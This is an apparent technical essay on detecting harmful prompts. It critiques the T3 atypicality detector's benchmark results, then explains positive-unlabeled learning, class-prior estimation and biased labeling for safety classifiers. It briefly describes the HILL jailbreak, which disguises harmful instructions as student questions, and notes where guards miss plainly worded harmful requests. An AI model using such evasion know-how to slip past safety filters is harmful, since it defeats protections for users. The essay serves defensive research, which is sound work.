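T3's most impressive result is its 2.0% on OffensEval. Ganguly and colleagues call this a 37-fold reduction from the best competing method, DuoGuard, at 75.2%. But Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, reached 51.7% on the same test, so the reduction is about 26-fold. On another set of tweets, T3's reduction from Perspective API is only threefold, from 10.7% to 3.5%. On the CivilComments dataset, Perspective API does slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

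Some comparisons also put Meta's LlamaGuard at a disadvantage. It normally gives a verdict instead of a graded score, so the researchers assigned fixed numbers to its verdicts. With so few distinct values, there may be no threshold close to the one that FPR@95 requires. LlamaGuard3-1B's FPR@95 on OffensEval was 100% with the fixed numbers and 70% when the researchers used the model's internal probabilities instead.

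T3 does worst on XSTest and BeaverTails, where DuoGuard does far better. Many prompts in these benchmarks are plainly worded questions, so T3 may miss them for the same reason it would miss the fraud request.

On OR-Bench, LlamaGuard3-1B has a lower FPR@95 than either version of T3 (14.8%, against 22.2% and 25.2%), although T3 ranks prompts slightly better overall. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that LlamaGuard has overfitted to this kind of data. But they fitted T3 to the benchmark for this test, replacing the general collections with 3,500 of OR-Bench's own benign prompts, which tend to trigger refusals. The result suggests that a guard can learn to accept such prompts if its safe sample contains plenty of them, which is what the nurse would need. It doesn't show that a guard built from general instructions can handle them.

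### Recognizing harm or recognizing the source

In most of these tests, the safe prompts come from the same collections as the training data, while the harmful prompts come from elsewhere. A detector could do very well on OffensEval by learning that tweets don't look like Alpaca instructions, even if it couldn't tell an offensive tweet from a friendly one. OffensEval also contains inoffensive tweets, so researchers could check whether T3 flags those just as often, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report such a test.

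The appendix on WildGuardMix has the same problem. That dataset includes benign prompts, but the safe half of the test again comes from the general collections. The test also counts every adversarial prompt as harmful, even when the dataset labels the underlying request benign. Flagging a harmless request in an unusual format therefore raises T3's score, so its AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 partly reflects over-refusal.

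T3's results across languages also have two possible explanations. The support vector machine version has an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues infer that harmful content leaves a similar geometric trace in all of them. But the safe data came from OpenAssistant, so a detector that recognized OpenAssistant prompts could produce the same scores.

Their best evidence against the fraud example comes from HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful instructions as a student's questions. After fitting to 1,250 prompts from Dolly, T3 separated 46 HILL prompts from other Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The disguise evidently didn't make the attacks look typical. However, the test included no innocent questions from real students in the same style, so T3 may have been detecting the style.

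Two tests take both classes from the same source. In one, the safe texts are the responses that raters preferred in hh-rlhf, and the harmful texts are the ones they rejected. Every method scored close to 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because even the preferred responses contain profanity and many pairs are almost identical. Their explanation is plausible, so the failure is weak evidence that T3 relies on the source. In the other test, OR-Bench, T3 scored 0.91 to 0.93, which suggests that it can detect real differences between safe and harmful requests when its sample covers the right kinds of safe prompt.

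T3 also reaches a high AUROC on most benchmarks with only 500 safe prompts. The researchers count this as a strength because a developer could start with little data. But 500 prompts can't represent everything people legitimately ask, so the tests probably contain few unusual safe prompts. No replication or published reply seems to have established yet how much of T3's performance comes from recognizing a prompt's source.

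### How the other prompts in a batch affect the score

Recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts that T3 examines at the same time. A benchmark may contain hundreds of similar harmful prompts, so the nearest neighbors of each one are often harmful too. The ball around each prompt is then small and contains few or no reference prompts, so the prompt looks atypical.

By contrast, recall and coverage can't show whether a lone prompt is harmful if the safe prompts that arrive with it come from the same population as the reference prompts. Suppose a harmful prompt arrives with 31 safe ones and k is 5, so its ball reaches the fifth-nearest of them. Any given reference prompt is equally likely to take each of the 32 places in the order of distance from the harmful prompt, so it has a 5 in 32 chance of landing inside the ball. A more unusual harmful prompt gets a bigger ball, so the chance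 stays the same.

This could matter a lot in deployment. One version of T3 checks text in batches of 32 while a model is writing. If 2% of requests are harmful, about 87% of batches contain at most one. If T3 compares prompts only within a batch, only precision and density can help identify a lone harmful request. On four benchmarks, FPR@95 was 21% to 35% with those two measures alone and 0.1% to 1.6% with all four.

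T3 inherits this dependence from Forte, an earlier detector for images. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the dependence in *FORTE* but consider it usually harmless, because the images to be checked normally include both familiar and foreign ones. The proportions of the mixture seem to matter too, given the symmetry argument. A Forte tutorial from the research institute ICICLE runs the detector on a batch of only foreign images, the easiest case for recall and coverage.

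### Atypicality as a reason to look closer

Ganguly and colleagues propose combining T3 with a reasoning-based guard, which would handle prompts near the boundary. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests a similar combination on failures unlike those in the monitors' training data. Adding two detectors of unusual text to a guard model raised recall from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than using a guard model 20 times the size. The combination still missed more than half of the failures.

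*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor uses novelty to choose what people review. Its system measures how far each conversation lies from its 10 nearest neighbors and clusters the unusual ones. Once a cluster has at least 30 members, a team judges whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. Confirmed harms then seed new training data for the guard.

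With this approach, a wave of questions from nurses could be labeled "benign" instead of being refused. The fraud request would still go unnoticed because reviewers see only conversations that look unusual.

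## Treating ordinary traffic as unlabeled data

Positive-unlabeled learning can flag possibly harmful requests that look typical by comparing known harmful prompts with a log of ordinary traffic. Suppose requests for emails asking customers to confirm their account details make up 20% of a developer's harmful examples but only 1% of its traffic. These requests deserve some suspicion, even though each one looks like office work. But the learner has to account for the harmful requests already in the log.

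### Subtracting the harmful requests

Suppose the developer has the log of 10,000 requests from the running example, without its labels, and 200 harmful prompts from a separate source, such as past abuse reports. We assume for now that these prompts are a random sample of all the harmful requests users send, which researchers call "selected completely at random", or SCAR. This assumption often fails for safety data, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Half of the 200 prompts are then openly harmful, and half have dangerous wording.

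Let p be the distribution of traffic, p_P that of harmful requests and p_N that of benign ones. Traffic is a mixture of the two:

p(x) = π · p_P(x) + (1 − π) · p_N(x)

Rearranging gives the benign part:

(1 − π) · p_N(x) = p(x) − π · p_P(x)

The developer can estimate p from the log and p_P from the harmful examples. If π is 2%, the log contains 200 harmful requests, 100 of each kind. Subtracting them gives the correct counts of benign requests, zero among the openly harmful ones and 400 among those with dangerous wording.

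If we label the whole log benign and train an ordinary classifier, it ranks requests correctly, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 is the wrong threshold for its scores. The training data contains 100 openly harmful requests labeled harmful and 100 from the log, so these requests score 0.5, exactly at the cutoff. For requests with dangerous wording, the counts are 100 and 500, so the score is 0.17.

These scores also depend on how many harmful examples the developer has collected. With 2,000 instead of 200 and the same traffic, the scores would be 0.91 and 0.67, and the classifier would refuse everything with dangerous wording.

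To correct a score g(x), the developer needs the class prior and the sizes of the two samples, n_P harmful examples and n_U log entries:

P(harmful | x) = π · (n_U / n_P) · g(x) / (1 − g(x))

Here π · n_U / n_P equals 1, so the scores of 0.5 and 0.17 become probabilities of 1 and 0.2. A wrong prior gives wrong answers, as the last two rows of this table show.

| | Openly harmful | Dangerous wording | Ordinary |
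|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the log | 100 | 500 | 9,400 |
| Score if the whole log counts as benign | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Benign requests left if π = 2% | 0 | 400 | 9,400 |
| Probability of harm if π = 2% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Benign requests left if π = 5% | −150 | 250 | 9,400 |
| "Probability" of harm if π = 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A prior of 5% implies 500 harmful requests, 250 of each kind, but the log has only 100 openly harmful requests. The negative count is a sign that 5% is too high. The 0.5 figure for dangerous wording comes from the same mistake but looks plausible by itself.

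### One sample or two

The example so far uses the two-sample setting, in which the harmful examples and the log come from separate sources. In the one-sample setting, reviewers label some of the harmful requests in the log itself. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gives a simple correction for this setting.

Take again the case in which reviewers have confirmed 50 of the 200 harmful requests. Let c be the chance that a harmful request gets a label, here 0.25, and let g(x) be the chance that a request with text x has one. Only harmful requests get labels, and under SCAR they all have the same chance of getting one. So g(x) is the probability that x is harmful multiplied by c, and

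P(harmful | x) = g(x) / c

The reviewers have labeled 25 of the 100 openly harmful requests (0.25) and 25 of the 500 with dangerous wording (0.05). Dividing both fractions by 0.25 gives 1 and 0.2, as before. Because the correction divides every score by the same number, a developer who only wants to rank requests can skip it.

Elkan and Noto's other method keeps two copies of each unlabeled request in the training data. One copy counts as harmful with weight w and the other as benign with weight 1 − w, where

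w = [(1 − c)/c] · g(x) / (1 − g(x))

For requests with dangerous wording, w is 0.158, which matches the log, where 75 of the remaining 475 are harmful. Both methods beat the best earlier method on a protein database with 2,453 known members of a category and 4,906 unlabeled records, 348 of which also belonged to the category.

In practice, c is unknown too. Elkan and Noto recommend estimating it as the average score of the labeled examples in a validation set. This works if no benign requests resemble harmful ones, but in safety data some do. In the running example, half of the labeled requests score 0.25 and half score 0.05, so the average is 0.15 and the implied prior is 3.3% instead of 2%. Using the highest score instead would give the correct 2% here. Elkan and Noto also consider that estimator, but they prefer the average because a single score is noisier.

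Developers can also go wrong by using a two-sample formula on one-sample data. Once reviewers remove their 50 confirmed cases from the log, the harmful share of the rest falls from 2% to (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ), or 1.5%, so subtracting 2% removes too much. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many published comparisons of algorithms had made this mistake. The affected algorithms got worse as the number of labels grew, when they should have improved.

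The remedy is to put the labeled examples back into the unlabeled pool when computing that pool's loss. Wang and colleagues corrected six algorithms this way. On one task built from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correction raised accuracy from 66% to 77% for a standard unbiased method and from 74% to 78% for its non-negative version, but one of the six algorithms did slightly worse.

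### A training loss without benign labels

A neural network doesn't estimate the distributions and subtract them. It learns by reducing an average loss, so the subtraction has to happen there. Write loss(+) for the penalty a prompt would incur if it were harmful, and loss(−) for the penalty if it were benign. With labels for both classes, the risk is

R = π · E_P[loss(+)] + (1 − π) · E_N[loss(−)]

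where E_P and E_N are averages over harmful and benign requests. Replacing the benign term with traffic minus harmful requests gives

R = π · E_P[loss(+)] + E_U[loss(−)] − π · E_P[loss(−)]

where E_U is the average over the log. This version needs no benign labels, and it is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true risk.

We can check the formula by counting each mistake as 1. A rule that refuses only openly harmful requests misses half of the harmful ones, so the first term is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The rule also refuses 1% of the log, which adds 0.01. Those refusals are all of harmful requests, so the last term subtracts 0.01. The total is 0.01, which matches the 100 mistakes the rule makes in 10,000 requests.

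Because of the minus sign, a flexible model can make the estimated risk negative, which is impossible for a true risk. Suppose it memorizes the 200 harmful examples, flags only those, and answers everything in the log. The first two terms are then 0 and the third is −0.02, so the estimate is −0.02. If the loss has no upper limit, training could keep lowering the estimate forever.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, prevent this by setting a floor under the benign part:

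R = π · E_P[loss(+)] + max{0, E_U[loss(−)] − π · E_P[loss(−)]}

During training, the non-negative method computes the benign part of the risk on small batches. If it falls too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again. The test task was telling even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits, 59,900 unlabeled digits and a network with tens of thousands of parameters. The unbiased method's risk on new digits rose as it overfitted. The non-negative method ended with a lower risk than either the unbiased method or an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

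The floor adds a small upward bias, which shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. It doesn't protect against a wrong prior, however, and can even make the consequences worse:

| Estimated risk | Refuse openly harmful requests only | Also refuse dangerous wording |
|---|---|---|
| Either version, π = 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased, π = 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Non-negative, π = 5% | 0.025 | 0.01 |

With the correct prior, both versions of the risk are lower for answering the requests with dangerous wording than for refusing them all. With a prior of 5%, the unbiased risk is the same for both rules, and the non-negative risk is lower for refusing. The floor in the non-negative version replaces an impossible value of −0.015 with zero, which hides the evidence that the prior is too high and raises the estimated risk of answering, the better rule.

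If the prior is right, unlabeled traffic can be surprisingly valuable. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that, under some conditions on the model and the loss, positive-unlabeled learning has a tighter error bound than ordinary two-class learning when

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

where n_N is the number of labeled benign examples. With 200 harmful prompts, 10,000 log entries and a prior of 2%, the inequality holds until n_N reaches about 7,400. This makes sense, because a log that is 98% benign is already close to a benign sample. But the result compares upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee which classifier would actually do better.

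In *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) try to keep these losses from favoring one class over the other. They observe that training with the non-negative risk drives the estimated benign part of the risk toward zero, which leaves the two classes with unequal error rates. They raise the floor on that part from zero to the estimated risk on the positive class, and also push the two risks toward equality. They report higher accuracy and more stable training than with other risk estimators.

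But a developer may not want equal error rates. If a guard misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of benign ones, it lets through 10 harmful requests in the running example and refuses 490 benign ones. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses a problem closer to this traffic, in which positives are rare and some are hard to tell from negatives. It combines a non-negative risk with a loss function suited to such data.

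### Estimating the class prior

All of these corrections need π, and nobody has counted the harmful requests in the log. The data does limit how many there can be. The harmful requests in any group can't outnumber all the requests in that group, so for every group S,

π ≤ (share of traffic in S) / (share of harmful examples in S)

Openly harmful requests make up 1% of traffic and 50% of the harmful examples, so π, the harmful share of traffic, is at most 1%/50%, or 2%. Requests with dangerous wording make up 5% of traffic and 50% of the harmful examples, which gives a weaker limit of 10%. The tightest limit is the smallest such ratio over all groups, which here is 2%, the true value of π.

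Any guard can supply an upper limit on the harmful share of traffic, because the harmful requests it flags can't outnumber all the requests it flags. If a guard flags 1% of traffic and 50% of the harmful examples, at most 2% of traffic is harmful. Shares estimated from 10,000 log entries and 200 harmful examples are uncertain, and allowing two standard errors on each raises the limit to about 2.8%.

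Smaller priors always fit the data too. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an argument that amounts to relabeling. If π were 1% instead of 2%, half of the supposedly harmful requests of each kind would be benign. The log and the harmful examples would look exactly the same, so no amount of such data could rule out the smaller prior. In the one-sample setting, the 50 confirmed violations rule out priors below 0.5%, but the data still fits any prior from 0.5% to 2%.

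*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) gives a condition, now called irreducibility, under which the smallest ratio equals π. In safety terms, the benign distribution must not be a mixture that contains the harmful distribution as one part. This means there must be groups of harmful requests with practically no benign requests among them. In the running example, the openly harmful requests satisfy the condition.

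A few benign requests can break the condition. Suppose 50 of the ordinary benign requests were instead worded like openly harmful ones, perhaps because novelists had typed them. Openly harmful wording would then make up 1.5% of traffic, and the smallest ratio would be 3%, although π is still 2%. The estimated probability of harm would rise from 0.67 to 1 for openly harmful wording and from 0.2 to 0.3 for dangerous wording. Neither change crosses a threshold of 0.5, so a modest error in the prior does not change any classifications here. An estimate of 5%, however, would bring dangerous wording to the threshold.

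Even when irreducibility holds, a finite sample can't guarantee much about π. In terms of harmful examples and traffic, Blanchard and colleagues show how to compute an upper limit on π that holds with a chosen confidence for any distributions. They also prove that no method can give a comparable lower limit above zero unless the inputs come from a finite set, because benign requests can resemble harmful ones so closely that only a much larger sample would show the difference. For the same reason, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) also notes, estimates of π can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly.

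### The same words from different users

Irreducibility is hardest to defend for dual-use text. A method that relies on it in effect assumes that the most suspicious wording in the log is always harmful, but a poisoner might type the same question about morphine as the nurse. Suppose that all 200 harmful requests share dangerous wording with 800 benign ones. This wording appears in 10% of traffic and 100% of the harmful examples, so the smallest ratio is 10%, five times the true prior. The corrected classifier would then assign all 1,000 requests a probability of 1 of being harmful, when the right figure is 0.2.

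*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes the same problem in marketing. A company wants to estimate what share of a population will buy its product, but no combination of age, income and other features makes a purchase certain. Estimators that assume irreducibility will overstate the share, however much data is available.

Their solution is to learn the true probability for one group. If s is the highest probability of harm within a group A, then

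π = s · (smallest ratio within A)

If reviewers find that 20% of the requests with dangerous wording are harmful, the prior is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. They can read a random sample instead of all 1,000 requests. Finding 20 harmful requests in a sample of 100 would put the prior between roughly 1.2% and 2.8%. If reviewers can say only that no more than half of these requests are harmful, that cautious upper limit on s still lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%.

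This only works if reviewers know something the text doesn't show, such as the account's history or what the user did with the answer. Reviewers who see only the morphine question can't determine s any better than the classifier can.

Mansouri and Ben-David show that a learner may need to know the prior, π. Their earlier bounds, which apply when some rule in the candidate class makes no mistakes, don't require this. If every rule in the class makes some mistakes, a learner that knows π needs about VC/ε² examples from each source to get within ε of the best rule, while one that doesn't know π may be unable to get close with any amount of data.

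Their proof uses an extreme case of dual use in which every user sends the same sentence. In one world 2% of users have harmful aims, and in another 98% do. In both worlds the harmful examples and the log contain only that sentence, so the learner must make the same decision. Whichever decision it makes, it will be wrong 98% of the time in one of the worlds, where the best rule is wrong 2% of the time. In general, when the prior π is below one half, the learner's error can be (1 − π)/π times the lowest possible error, or 49 times at a prior of 2%.

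Mansouri and Ben-David also give a learner that never does worse than this factor, apart from sampling error. It minimizes the share of traffic refused plus the share of harmful examples missed. In the original running example, refusing only openly harmful requests gives 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51, while also refusing requests with dangerous wording gives 0.06 + 0 = 0.06. The learner therefore chooses the second rule, which refuses all 400 benign requests with dangerous wording. Its error is 4%, compared with 1% for the best rule.

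An approximate prior improves the guarantee considerably. If the true prior is 2%, an estimate of 3% limits the factor to 2, and an estimate of 5% limits it to 4. Underestimates are riskier for this guarantee, which disappears at an estimate of 1%.

Developers don't need to know the prior, π, if they fix the recall they want. The share of traffic that a guard refuses is π times its recall plus (1 − π) times its false-positive rate. Among guards with the same recall, the one that refuses the least traffic therefore has the lowest false-positive rate, whatever π is. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this approach finds the best guard for the chosen recall as the samples grow. But developers still have to choose the recall. In the running example, if the guard can't tell harmful requests with dangerous wording from benign ones, a 95% target means refusing 90% of the requests with that wording,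 including 360 benign ones.

### Harmful prompts in the benign pool

Many developers will simply use the log as a supply of benign prompts for refusal training. They might pair every request with a helpful answer, then add the 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The pool is 98% benign, which sounds clean. Contamination can be much heavier in medical data. Liu and colleagues cite a prostate cancer study in which 20% to 40% of the supposedly healthy comparison group had undetected cancer.

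The share of hidden harmful prompts averages 2% but varies widely by kind of request. It is zero for ordinary requests, 20% for those with dangerous wording and 100% for openly harmful ones. A model trained on this mixture would receive 100 openly harmful prompts with refusals and 100 with helpful answers. A language model samples its responses in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, so if it fitted the data exactly, the misplaced score of 0.5 would become its refusal rate and it would refuse such prompts half the time.

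The obvious remedy is to filter the log before training, but a filter can also remove the benign examples that the model most needs.

| Benign pool | Harmful share of the pool | Harmful share of dangerous wording | Benign prompts with dangerous wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| Without openly harmful requests | 1% | 20% | 400 |
| Also without dangerous wording | 0% | – | 0 |

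Removing the openly harmful requests is clearly worthwhile, since it removes no benign examples. Also removing requests with dangerous wording would eliminate the remaining harmful ones, but it would eliminate every benign request near the boundary too. Only pretraining could then lead the model to answer the nurse. Keeping the requests with dangerous wording means training the model to help with 100 harmful requests. A developer might accept that for homework fraud, but for weapons would probably pay reviewers to sort the 500 requests into harmful and benign.

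Automated sorting could reduce that work. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious-prompt detector for models that accept both images and text. It treats user prompts as a mixture of benign and malicious ones and trains without a labeled harmful set. The method takes the model's internal representation of each prompt and finds the few directions in which the representations vary most. Malicious prompts tend to lie far out along these directions, so the method scores each prompt by how far out it lies, splits the log at a threshold score and trains a classifier on the two parts. The classifier matters because rewording a harmless prompt can raise its distance-based score.

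When 0.5% of the log was malicious, the classifier, using a Qwen model, reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 on three test sets. The average was 0.95, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.4 judging the prompts. With a single malicious prompt in the training log (0.1%), the AUROC on one of the sets was still 0.88.

However, Fang and colleagues did use 100 labeled prompts to choose the threshold, the number of directions and the layer of the model to read. In the test with one malicious prompt in the log, much of the information about harm may have come from those 100 prompts. The AUROC scores also don't show how many benign prompts the detector would remove from a training pool.

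Fang and colleagues checked whether the detector mistakes unfamiliar prompts for malicious ones. They added 200 benign exam questions from a university-level benchmark to the training log and 200 more to the test set. The exam questions differed from the other benign prompts more than the malicious prompts did, but most still received low scores. But exam questions have little to do with any forbidden topic, so a detector could pass this test and still discard the 400 benign requests with dangerous wording.

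## When the labeled examples are a biased sample

The corrections for unlabeled traffic assume that the labeled harmful prompts are a random sample of all the harmful requests users send. Safety teams rarely collect them that way. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, write the attacks that occur to them. A template can turn one attack into a thousand near-copies. Reviewers often see cases from a log only because an earlier filter flagged them, so the cases they confirm include nothing the filter missed. Developers who generate prompts with a model may discard the hard ones. Security blocklists have a similar bias. They tend to hold widely known kinds of malicious data, as Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*.

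Let e(x) be the chance that a harmful request with text x gets a label, which researchers call its propensity score. What a learner can recover depends on what it can assume about the labels:

- **Selected completely at random (SCAR).** The propensity is the same for every harmful request, so the earlier corrections recover the probability of harm if the learner knows the class prior.
- **Selected at random (SAR).** The propensity may vary with the features of the request. Despite the name, the labeled prompts are a biased sample. Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed this assumption in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. A learner can still recover the probability of harm if it knows the propensities and none of them is zero.
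- **Arbitrary positive shift.** The labeled prompts may look nothing like the harmful requests users send now. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) show in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* that a learner can still recover a classifier if it has two unlabeled logs, knows the class prior of each, and can count on benign traffic being the same in both.

### How easy examples hide harm

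In the running example, half of the 200 harmful requests are openly harmful and half have dangerous wording. Suppose the developer also has 200 labeled prompts from a separate source, but 190 of them are openly harmful because those are easiest to find.

| | Openly harmful | Dangerous wording |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the log | 100 | 500 |
| Labeled prompts in a random sample | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated probability of harm, π = 2% | 1 | 0.2 |
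| Labeled prompts in the biased sample | 190 | 10 |
| Estimated probability of harm, π = 2% | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Estimated probability of harm, π taken from the biased sample | 1 | 0.01 |

The estimated share of requests with dangerous wording that are harmful falls from 20% to 2%. Suppose the developer considers one missed harmful request as bad as ten needless refusals. Refusing is then the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The model would refuse the requests with dangerous wording if it used the correct estimate, but with the biased one it answers them all and misses half of the harmful requests.

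The impossible probability of 1.9 for openly harmful requests is a warning that something is wrong, but the warning disappears if the developer estimates the class prior, π, from the same prompts. Openly harmful requests make up 1% of traffic and 95% of the labeled prompts, so the estimated prior can be at most 1.05%. With that prior, every estimate looks plausible, and the estimate for dangerous wording is even lower.

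Thin benign data causes the opposite error, needless refusals, and the two errors can cancel out. With random labels and real traffic as the reference, dangerous wording appears in 50% of the harmful examples and 5% of the reference, a ratio of ten. If biased labeling lowers the first figure to 5% and thin benign data lowers the second to 0.5%, the ratio is still ten. A developer who then fixed only the benign data, by switching to real traffic, would lower the ratio to 1, and dangerous wording would no longer count as evidence of harm.

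### Weighting the rare labels

Now suppose the labels come from the log itself. Reviewers have confirmed 40 of its 200 harmful requests, 38 of them openly harmful and 2 with dangerous wording. As before, the labels are biased, with 95% of them for openly harmful requests. The propensity is 0.38 for openly harmful requests and 0.02 for harmful ones with dangerous wording.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) correct for this in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* by weighting each labeled example by 1/e(x). The two labeled requests with dangerous wording count as 50 harmful requests each, or 100 in total. The other 98 are still in the log, where the learner treats them as benign. The method cancels them by adding a benign copy of each labeled request with a weight of −49. That leaves 498 − 98 = 400 benign requests with dangerous wording, which is the correct number. Bekker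 and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is unbiased when the propensities are correct.

Large weights also make the estimate more sensitive to chance. If each of the 100 harmful requests with dangerous wording has a 2% chance of being labeled, there is a 13% chance that none will be, and the estimate for the whole group is then zero. Large weights also magnify small errors in the propensity. If the developer estimates the propensity at 1% instead of 2%, the estimate doubles to 200 harmful requests. The same one-point error for openly harmful requests, 37% instead of 38%, changes their estimate only from 100 to 103. *PUe* (2026) warns that the bias can become large when propensity estimates are close to zero. Its method estimates propensities with a neural network and adds a penalty that keeps the network from assigning values near 1 to labeled examples and near 0 to unlabeled ones.

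If the propensity really is zero, no weight can help. For example, an earlier filter may never flag polite requests for fraudulent emails, which leaves no labeled examples of them to weight.

### When nobody knows the selection rule

Developers usually don't know the propensities. They can measure only how often each kind of request has a label, which is the product of two unknowns:

share with a label = (probability of harm) × (propensity)

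Reviewers labeled 2 out of 500 requests with dangerous wording as harmful, or 0.4%. It could be that 20% of these requests are harmful and reviewers label 2% of the harmful ones, or that 2% are harmful and reviewers label 20% of those. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many such pairs explain the same data. The trivial one is that only 0.4% are harmful and reviewers have already labeled them all.

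A learner therefore needs an assumption about how reviewers choose. Each of the assumptions below fits the running example's labels perfectly.

| Assumption | Harmful share of dangerous wording | Implied class prior |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have labeled every harmful request | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All harmful requests have the same propensity, and openly harmful wording is always harmful | 1% | 1.05% |
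| Propensity is proportional to the probability of harm | 10% | 1.5% |
| The text alone settles whether a request is harmful | 100% | 6% |
| True values | 20% | 2% |

Gerych and colleagues offer methods based on the third and fourth assumptions. The third seems reasonable for safety data, because reviewers are more likely to recognize obvious cases. It also requires that some kind of request is certainly harmful, and the method takes the highest label rate, 38%, as the propensity for that kind. The resulting estimate of 10% is still too low because the bias in the example is steeper than proportional. The fourth assumption suits photographs, where an object is either present or not, but it fails for dual-use requests. Under this assumption, the model would refuse all 400 benign requests with dangerous wording.

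Choosing the wrong assumption can lead to many more errors. When Gerych and colleagues made the propensity proportional to the class probability in a dataset of census records, the method built for that pattern misclassified 25% of the records, while the method that assumes the features determine the class misclassified 75%.

Assuming a mathematical form for the two unknowns helps only partly. According to *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023), if both follow logistic curves, the data determines the two curves but not which curve belongs to which unknown. In the running example, a 20% harmful share with a 2% propensity would fit the data as well as a 2% harmful share with a 20% propensity. The paper adds a condition on the size of the coefficients to determine which is which.

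Bekker and colleagues assume instead that the propensity depends on fewer features than harmfulness does. For example, users might be able to report harmful conversations in a company's app but not in its developer interface. If reports don't depend on a conversation's wording, the developer can split the log by product and apply the SCAR methods within each part, though each part still needs an assumption such as irreducibility. When there are too many combinations of features to split the log this way, Bekker and colleagues propose SAR-EM, which alternates between estimating which unlabeled examples belong to the labeled class and refitting its models of class and propensity.

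On eight datasets, SAR-EM almost always beat methods that assumed SCAR. Treating every unlabeled example as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods too. A SCAR method is meant to flag the right total number of examples, so when it misses positives, it also flags negatives in their place. But the experiments used artificial features to decide which examples got labels, and the propensities ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8. In safety data, whether an example gets labeled probably depends on its wording, which the classifier also needs.

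A developer can test for bias before trying to correct it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) describe a test in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. It adds the most suspicious unlabeled examples to the labeled ones until the set is as large as the class prior implies. It then repeatedly assigns labels at random within this set and compares the real labels with the random ones. With a prior of 2%, the set would contain 100 openly harmful requests and 100 with dangerous wording. If 40 were labeled at random, about 20 would be openly harmful, so the 38 among the real labels would be a clear sign of bias.

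The test assumes that the prior is known. If the developer estimates it from the biased labels and gets 1.05%, the set contains 100 openly harmful requests and only 5 with dangerous wording. 95% of the set is then openly harmful, the same share as among the labels, so the test doesn't detect the bias.

A prior from another source can determine more than the test can. If 2% of traffic is harmful, there are 200 harmful requests. If these include all 100 openly harmful requests and no ordinary ones, the other 100 must have dangerous wording, which gives the correct harmful share for that wording, 20%. A rough range for the propensity also helps. If reviewers label between 1% and 5% of the harmful requests that have dangerous wording, between 8% and 40% of all requests with that wording are harmful.

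Reviewers can also supply the missing information. Kumagai and colleagues ask for a confidence score with each label, which is the probability that a request with that text is harmful. Dividing this probability by the share of such requests that have labels gives the right weight. For dangerous wording, that is 0.2/0.004, or 50 again. Reviewers would have to estimate how often the text comes from someone with harmful aims. If they instead reported how sure they were about the case they had just confirmed, they could enter 100%, which would give a weight of 250.

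The method can learn the best ranking of requests even if the confidence scores are consistently too high or too low, as long as their order is right, and it doesn't need the class prior. On handwritten digits, it reached an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.877 when every confidence score was set to 1. But the confidence scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled examples, which a developer with one-sided data wouldn't have. With scores from human annotators, AUROC rose only from 0.819 to 0.829 on one image dataset and didn't improve on another.

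### Harm that looks nothing like the labels

Attackers change their methods, so last year's labels may not include any of this year's attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd address this by learning what benign traffic looks like. Suppose last year's log contained 100 role-play requests, all benign. This year's log has the same size and class prior but contains 200 role-play requests. If benign users haven't changed their habits, about 100 of this year's role-play requests must be harmful, even though no labeled prompt resembles them.

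One version of the method has two steps. The first uses the old labels and the old log to estimate the probability that each old request is benign, then weights each request by that probability. The weighted requests substitute for a labeled benign sample. The second step compares them with the new log to find the requests that benign traffic doesn't account for.

In a test on newsgroup posts, the labeled class covered entirely different topics in training and testing. The methods in the paper misclassified 5.6% to 7.1% of posts, while an ordinary non-negative method misclassified 35.3%. The ordinary method did better when there was no shift, so correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can reduce accuracy.

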